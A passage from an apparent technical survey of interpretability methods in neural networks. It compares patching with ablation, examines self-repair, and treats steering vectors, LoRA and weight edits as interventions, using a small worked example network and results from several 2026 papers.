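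MambaVision's blocks do something important as a group that barely shows up in single ablations. Removing all blocks of one type reduced performance by 3.7 to 8.4 times as much as the single ablations added together, far more than in the shuffled versions.

### Why patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can rank the same components differently even in a network with no nonlinear steps. The table shows the output of the example network on the base input, where y is normally 8.

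| Intervention | On h1 | On h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from the source input | 7 | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 4 | 4 |
| Mean ablation | 7.5 | 5 |

Patching makes h2 look six times as important as h1, while zero ablation makes them look equally important. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, explains why. Suppose a component contributes β × α(x) to the output, where α(x) depends on the input and β is a fixed weight. Patching it from input A into input B changes the output by β × (α(A) − α(B)), the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. Zero ablation changes the output by −β × α(B), which depends only on its contribution on B. For example, if a component always adds 4, patching it has no effect, but zero ablation lowers the output by 4.

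The opposite can happen when components are redundant. Khemais gives an example with only two components. Each contributes 1 on input A and −0.5 on input B, so their sum is 2 on A and −1 on B. The network's answer depends on whether the sum is positive.

- Patching either component from A into B changes the sum from −1 to 0.5, which flips the answer.
- Deleting either component on B changes the sum from −1 to −0.5, which doesn't.

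A researcher who only patched would conclude that each component controls the answer, while one who only ablated would conclude that neither matters. Both measurements are correct, and no component has compensated for the ablation.

Khemais found a similar disagreement in a small transformer trained to look up the value for a key. A marker indicated whether the key was written plainly or in a code. Patching one site flipped the answer in 85% of test pairs. Deleting the relevant directions from the weights feeding that site still left the network correct on 57% of inputs in the receiving format.

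### Apparent self-repair

Ablating one component of a language model often does less harm than expected, because later components change their output in ways that partly compensate. Researchers call this self-repair, and McGrath and colleagues named it the Hydra effect. It makes ablation results difficult to trust, since a component can look unimportant only because later components compensated for its removal.

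Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this isn't repair. Suppose the example network has an extra unit k = −0.5 × h1, which it adds to the output. On the base input k is −2 and y is 6. Zero ablation of h1 removes its direct contribution of 4, but k rises from −2 to 0, so y falls by only 2, to 4. k follows the same rule as before. It was already cancelling half of h1's direct contribution, and when the ablation removes both, k appears to have repaired half the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight.

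To test this, they varied the strength of the intervention. For an activation with value a on one input and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint. Setting the activation to v then has the dose

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. On the base input, with the source input as partner, zero ablation has a dose of −7 for h1 and about −0.33 for h2. Zeroing h1 on the source input has a dose of +7. These are three very different changes, even though a researcher might think of each as "removing" an activation. Mean ablation has a dose of 0 for this pair, but in real data the doses varied from pair to pair and reached 5.1 in magnitude.

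The contribution of a component that switches on to repair damage should stay flat until the dose reaches some threshold, while a counterweight's contribution should change linearly with the dose. Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models on judging factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the dose to these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 downstream directions.

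Of these, 68 had a reliably nonzero slope, and 52 of them were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the researchers could test followed the same law, and all seven were counterweights.

I find this convincing for the components Ahmad and colleagues measured, but not as an explanation of all self-repair. Their main experiments used one task and one position in the text, and they chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. A component that does nothing in the normal network and becomes active only after an ablation would be real self-repair, and the researchers say their results don't rule this out.

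The type of intervention also limits what researchers can learn from these experiments. A hard intervention on h1 gives k the same value on both inputs, so it can remove the usual difference in k but can't reverse it. Reversing it requires setting h1 to 3 on the base input and 4 on the source input, so the researcher needs an intervention that depends on the input.

### Whether a concept is used, and how

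When erasing a concept damages some behavior and a matched control doesn't, the behavior probably depends on what the erasure removed. A lack of damage is weaker evidence that the behavior doesn't depend on the concept, because the network may also encode the concept elsewhere or in a nonlinear form that the erasure missed.

Neither result explains how the network uses the concept. Geiger and colleagues make this precise by summarizing an ablation experiment as a model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the ablation has taken place. The output is the network's usual one unless the switch is on, in which case it is whatever degraded behavior the researcher expects, such as wrong captions for pictures of dogs. Whatever type of intervention an ablation performs on the neurons, in this model it is the same hard intervention, which turns the switch on.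 The model has no variable for the concept, so it can't represent what the network would do if the concept had a different value.

The example network's output can be written as y = 3 × u − w, and a second network's as y = u² − w. On the base input, where u is 3 and w is 1, both give 8. Projecting out u leaves −w, which is −1, in both networks, so this ablation can't distinguish multiplying u by 3 from squaring it. Setting u to 1 can, because the first network then gives 2 and the second gives 0.

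Even the kind of error that an ablation causes can be misleading. In one of the transformers that Khemais trained to read plain and coded keys, deleting a direction from one attention head made the network decode 93% of the plain keys. Deleting directions from both that head and the MLP in its layer made the network treat 97.7% of the coded keys as plain. The first result suggests that the head stops the network from decoding, while the second suggests that the head and the MLP make it decode.

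## Steering, scaling and weight edits

To steer a language model, researchers change its activations during a run so that it behaves more in some chosen way, such as refusing harmful requests or filling its answers with emojis. The most common method adds a fixed vector:

h → h + α × v

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. Patching replaces the old activation, while steering shifts it by the same amount on every input.

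### Building the vector

Most steering vectors are differences between activations on contrasting prompts. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes two versions. Activation Addition subtracts the activations on one prompt from those on its opposite, such as "Hate" from "Love". Contrastive Activation Addition averages these differences over many pairs of prompts, so the vector depends less on the wording of any one prompt.

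In the example network, we can contrast the inputs (3, 1) and (5, 3), where x1 is 2 more than x2, with (1, 1) and (3, 3), where the two are equal. The hidden activations average (6, 2) over the first pair and (4, 0) over the second, so the difference v is (2, 2). On the input (1, 1), adding v changes the activations from (2, 0) to (4, 2) and the output from 2 to 8, the same values that the input (3, 1) produces. On the base input, (3, 1), adding v changes the activations to (6, 4) and the output to 14, as if x1 had been 5.

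How well a steering vector works in a language model depends a lot on which activations are averaged to make it. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice. To get emojis, for example, a researcher could average the activations over an emoji-heavy answer, or take the activation at the last token of a prompt that asks for emojis. Across three models and four kinds of task, vectors from the last prompt token had an average success rate of 48%, compared with 20% for vectors from answers. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best vectors come from activations just before a model produces the behavior, not from text that already contains it.

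### Why steering is an interventional

If F is the layer's old mechanism and x is the network's input, steering replaces F with

I⟨F⟩(x) = F(x) + α × v

The new mechanism contains the old one, so the layer's value still varies with the input. On the source input, (1, 2), adding (2, 2) changes the activations from (3, −1) to (5, 1) and the output from 1 to 7. A hard intervention that set the layer to (6, 4), its steered value on the base input, would make the output 14 on both inputs.

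Steering twice doubles the shift, because shifts form a group under addition. The base activations go from (4, 2) to (6, 4) to (8, 6). The output goes from 8 to 14 to 20, so the effect on the output doubles too, though it might not in a nonlinear network.

Causal notation can hide the fact that steering depends on the original activation h. Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, define steering as the map from h to h + δ, but then write it as do(H ← h + δ) and call it a constant assignment. That is correct for a single run, but not across a dataset, because h varies from run to run.

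### Scaling, rotation and conditions

Other steering methods use the old activation in more complicated ways. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) adds λ times the activation's projection onto the steering direction, which multiplies the activation's component along that direction by 1 + λ. Setting λ to −1 removes that component, which is the projection discussed under ablation.

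Doan and colleagues describe two more methods, both from 2025. Angular Steering rotates activations within a plane. Conditional Activation Steering adds a vector only when the input belongs to a certain category, which allows rules such as "refuse if the request is harmful".

The table applies simple versions of these rules to the base activations, (4, 2).

| Rule | Once | Twice |
|---|---|---|
| Add (2, 2) | (6, 4) | (8, 6) |
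| Double both activations | (8, 4) | (16, 8) |
| Halve the part along (1, 1) | (2.5, 0.5) | (1.75, −0.25) |
| Remove the part along (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Rotate by 90 degrees | (−2, 4) | (−4, −2) |
| Rotate until h2 is 0 and h1 is positive | (4.47, 0) | (4.47, 0) |
| Add (2, 2) if h1 is below 5 | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |

All seven are interventionals on the neurons, and two are also hard interventions in other coordinates. Removing the part along (1, 1) sets u to 0, and rotating to a fixed angle sets the angle if we describe the layer by its length and angle. Rotating *by* a fixed angle doesn't set anything, and four rotations by 90 degrees restore the original activations.

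The conditional rule behaves like these two on this input, but not on (1, 1). There the activations start at (2, 0), the first application gives (4, 2), and the second gives (6, 4), because h1 is still below 5 after the first. If the condition depended on the prompt instead of the edited activation, the second application would always repeat the first.

Researchers can also train the edit. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the added vector a function of the current activation, δh(h). This function can be linear and act on only a few directions, as in the existing method ReFT, or it can be a small two-layer network. These edits are also interventionals, unless training happens to find a function that cancels the old activation exactly.

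### One vector at every position is a bias

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b, called the bias. Adding a steering vector to the result gives

(W × x + b) + α × v = W × x + (b + α × v)

Steering is therefore the same as changing the bias from b to b + α × v, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works*. In the example network, both biases are 0, so adding (2, 2) changes the mechanisms to h1 = x1 + x2 + 2 and h2 = x1 − x2 + 2.

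The match also holds for the residual stream. Each block ends by adding a linear layer's output to the stream, so adding a vector to the stream just after the block has the same effect as adding it to that layer's bias.

A steering vector can match a change to a bias only if it is added at every position in the text and on every run, because a bias always applies. Ye and colleagues add their vector only while the model is generating its answer, which no fixed change to a bias can reproduce. The bias must also be in the right place. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) compares a steering vector with a bias inside a block, where a function f is applied after the bias is added and before the result reaches the residual stream. The vector and the inner bias therefore receive different gradients in training.

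Some researchers train only these vectors and leave all other weights fixed. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several solutions to a problem and gets a reward for each correct answer. The resulting model has been trained in the usual sense, but a few lines of code that add the vectors to the original model would reproduce it.

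### From a bias to a weight matrix

Changing W as well makes the added vector depend on the layer's input. LoRA, a popular method for fine-tuning with little compute, adds the product of two thin matrices, B × A, to W. In the simplest case, each matrix is a single vector, and *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes the result as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

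For example, if the direction is (2, 2) and its weight is x2, steering adds (2, 2) on the base input and (4, 4) on the source input. The layer becomes h1 = x1 + 3 × x2 and h2 = x1 + x2.

*Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) replaces examples in the prompt with edits to a model's attention outputs. It fits two kinds of edit, one that changes only the bias and a full edit that also changes the weights. For the bias-only edit, the best solution is the average difference between activations, the same formula as in Contrastive Activation Addition. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the bias from the full edit had a cosine similarity of 0.64 with the bias fitted on its own (1 would mean the same direction), so the weight changes did more than refine a fixed shift.

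Xu and colleagues write the three kinds of edit in a common form, where m is the strength:

| Edit | Change in the layer's output |
|---|---|
| Steering vector | m × Δb |
| LoRA | m × B × A × x |
| Weights and bias | m × (ΔW × x + Δb) |

They then varied m in two language models and measured preference and utility. Preference is how much more probability the model gives to an answer with the desired trait, such as a positive restaurant review, than to a matched answer without it. Utility is based on the total probability of the two answers, since an incoherent model would give both a low probability. All three methods produced similar curves. Preference rose roughly in proportion to m at first and then leveled off, while utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction.

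The formulas in the table help explain the similarity. For any given x, each formula is m times a fixed vector, so all three edits move the activation along a straight line. The edits differ in how that vector changes from one input to another, which curves averaged over many inputs show poorly. The utility score is also rather strict, because a fluent third answer lowers it as much as nonsense does.

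### Replacing a layer or updating it

A weight edit can be soft or functional, depending on whether the researcher supplies the new weights or a change to the old ones. Installing the layer h1 = x1 + 3 × x2 and h2 = x1 + x2 is a soft intervention, even if the layer took months to train. Adding 2 to both weights on x2 is a functional intervention. As with adding 5 to h1, the two edits match on the example network but not on the retrained one, in which h1 = 2 × x1 + x2. On the base input, the retrained network still outputs 14 with the installed layer, but outputs 17 with the update.

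Fine-tuning can therefore be either a soft intervention or an interventional. Training for another thousand steps on a given set of examples is an interventional, because the outcome depends on the starting weights. A file with the complete fine-tuned weights defines a soft intervention, because loading it overwrites the existing weights. A LoRA file contains only the update, so loading it is an interventional, and adding the same update twice doubles the change to the weights.

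*Steer2Edit* (2026) turns a steering vector into weight edits without training. For each component, it calculates an output direction, a strength, and an input direction that fits what the component already contributes. The update is added to the old weights and also depends partly on them.

Adila and colleagues asked when steering can replace fine-tuning. They considered the MLP, which multiplies its input by two matrices, combines the results into a vector m, and multiplies m by a third matrix. For small changes, altering the first two matrices has an effect of the same form as shifting the MLP's input. Changing the third matrix by ΔW adds a term, ΔW × m, which a shift after the MLP provides but a shift of its input does not. The required shift generally depends on the input, so a single fixed vector is not enough.

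Their own method trains a shift that depends on the activation and applies it after the whole block. Its average accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's, while training 0.04% as many parameters.

Larger changes to a block's weights and to its output can still have different effects. Suppose a block computes x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. It returns 2 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1, and we want 3 and −2. Reweighting F can't change the second value, because F(−1) is 0. Multiplying the block's output by a constant changes both values in the same proportion, and adding a constant moves both in the same direction. Doubling the output and halving F gives 2 × (x + F(x) / 2), which returns 3 and −2. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of edit together improved results by up to 3.8%, provided that a constraint stopped the edits from learning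 the same thing.

### Steering as a change in prior belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues offer an explanation of what the added vector does to a model's behavior. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2026), they treat the model as weighing two hypotheses, for instance that it should answer as a narcissist or as its usual self. Examples in the prompt are evidence for one of them. Steering changes the prior odds, the odds before any evidence. Their formula for the log odds of the target hypothesis is

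log odds = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log prior odds without steering. The other letters, including α, which earlier stood for the steering strength, are constants fitted to the model's answers. The exponent makes each new example count for less than the one before.

Suppose b is −4, a is 2, and the evidence term is half the square root of N. Without steering, the model needs 64 examples for the target behavior to reach a probability of 50%. With m = 1, it needs only 16. This steering raises the probability from about 2% to 12% when there are no examples, and from 50% to 88% when there are 64. A constant shift in the log odds can therefore change the probability much more in one prompt than in another.

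Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with yes-or-no questions about five personas, using up to 128 examples. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities. Half the questions called for a "yes" and half for a "no", so a vector that only made "yes" more likely couldn't have produced this result.

The formula fits averages over many prompts, not single answers, and the fit breaks down at large steering strengths. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini. Because the formula describes behavior, it would fit equally well if the network had no separate variable for the prior.

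### Control without explanation

Geiger and colleagues argue that steering can show how to control a network without showing how it reasons. In their view, a successful patching analysis implies some ability to control the network, but successful steering doesn't imply that patching would work. Steering can push an activation to values that no input produces. It can even act on an activation that has the same value on every input, where patching would never change anything.

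The dormant activation d from the earlier example is such a case. It is always 0 but has a weight of 6 in the output, so adding 1 to it raises the output by 6 on every input. Adding (2, 2) to the hidden activations has the same effect, so someone who looked only at outputs couldn't tell the two steering methods apart. Patching distinguishes them, because copying d from another input replaces 0 with 0 and leaves the output unchanged, while copying h1 and h2 changes it.

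Geiger and colleagues still include steering in their framework. A researcher can pair each steering intervention on the network with an interventional on a simpler model and check whether the results match. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues fits this description well, because adding m × v to the activations corresponds to adding a × m to the log odds. The formula is a tested model of how to control the network. To explain how the network reasons, it would also have to predict what happens when researchers patch the supposed belief from one prompt into another.

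The same gap affects the claim that steering works through mediators. Doan and colleagues trained steering vectors together with a mask that sets most of their entries to zero. On power-seeking, wealth-seeking and hallucination, vectors that changed only 10% to 30% of the dimensions were 97% to 100% as effective as full vectors. Doan and colleagues take this as evidence that a small set of dimensions carries each behavior. But training selected those dimensions because changing them steers the behavior, and it might have selected d for the same reason. Patching the same dimensions with values from natural runs would test mediation more directly.

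### Steering and patching at the same place

Shih, Winnicki and Darve made such a comparison in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). They gave language models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of each prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that "dog" might go with "gato". They then tried to restore the right behavior on the shuffled prompt by changing the last token's activation at a single block.

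One method patched in the activation from the correct prompt. Another added a steering vector made from the average outputs of a few influential attention heads. The score is the gain in the log probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, scaled so that 1 is the gain from patching the last token at that block and every later one. The last of those patches already fixes the model's next-token prediction, so a score of 1 is roughly the benefit of having seen the correct examples.

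| Change at one block | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, shrunk to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the size of the steering vector | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's steering vector, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
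| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The steering vector worked and the patch didn't, so steering can't have worked by recreating the activation that the correct prompt produces at that point. The vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

On any one prompt, patching is the same as adding the difference between the two activations, so the type of intervention does not explain the different results. In the fourth row of the table, that same difference is enlarged before it is added, and in Qwen this works as well as steering. Size is therefore mostly what matters in Qwen. In Llama, direction matters too, since only the task's own vector had a clear positive effect.

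Further tests counted against the idea that the vector puts the model into a lasting "translate" state. When Shih and colleagues added the vector and subtracted it a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared. It survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network. When they assigned the answers to arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels, the unsteered models mostly followed the swap, but the effect of steering did not.

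These results cover one task, one layer and one strength per model, chosen because steering worked well there. The patch also left all earlier tokens as they were on the shuffled prompt, so the task information may have been in other positions. The experiment supports Geiger and colleagues' claim that controlling a model needn't reveal its normal computation, but it doesn't show how often control fails to reveal it.

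### An added vector that the model computes with

Shih and colleagues also found an additive edit that does reveal something about the computation. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They left the written text unchanged and edited the activation at the token for that bit, adding the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 directions.

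If the edit changes the model's record of the state, the model should apply the next move to the new state. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, which wouldn't happen with a vector that just pushed the model toward a particular answer.

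Ordinary steering on the first version of the task produced the desired next state 64% of the time, but at most 13% of the steering vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions. Steering therefore did not directly edit the record the researchers had found, though it may have influenced the state by some other route.

Shih and colleagues use these cases to set out what evidence different claims require. An edit that changes the answer shows a direct effect on the output if it is made at the very end of the network, and shows that later layers respond if it is made earlier. To claim that an edit has changed a state the model computes with, a researcher has to vary the next operation and check that each result is right for the edited state. That test requires knowing the correct rule, which is easy in a designed task and much harder for something like honesty.

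Geiger and colleagues' warning therefore concerns the evidence, not addition. The edit to the hidden bit is an interventional of the same general form as steering, and it supports a claim about reasoning because the researchers checked what the model did next.

### When steering fails and patching partly works

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found nearly the reverse of the result with shuffled examples. In their grid task, the language model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, reasoning in text before each move. The researchers edited its activations over the last 12 tokens of that reasoning and recorded whether it switched to the move they intended.

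| Edit to the last 12 reasoning tokens | Switched to the intended move |
|---|---|
| Add a vector associated with the move | 3.6% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 3.6% |
| Patch a few directions from another run | 0% |
| Patch the whole state from another run | 20.8% |

Skipping an attention or MLP block at one layer changed the move in up to 29.2% of cases. An ablation has no intended move, so any change counts and the figure isn't comparable with the others. By that looser standard, patching the whole state changed the move in 25.0% of cases.

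Editing the text was far more effective. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct made the model switch to that choice in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure of its first choice.

The classifier could predict from the edited activations how decided the model was, but not which move it preferred, so its success didn't imply that steering there would work. Okcu and colleagues also had no steering vector known to work on this model, so they couldn't check whether the method itself caused the failure. They don't conclude that the model doesn't use the information at this site.

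The result qualifies one half of Geiger and colleagues' claim. Successful patching gives a researcher some control over a network, but it may require copying the entire state from another run, and there may be no single vector that achieves the same control on every input.
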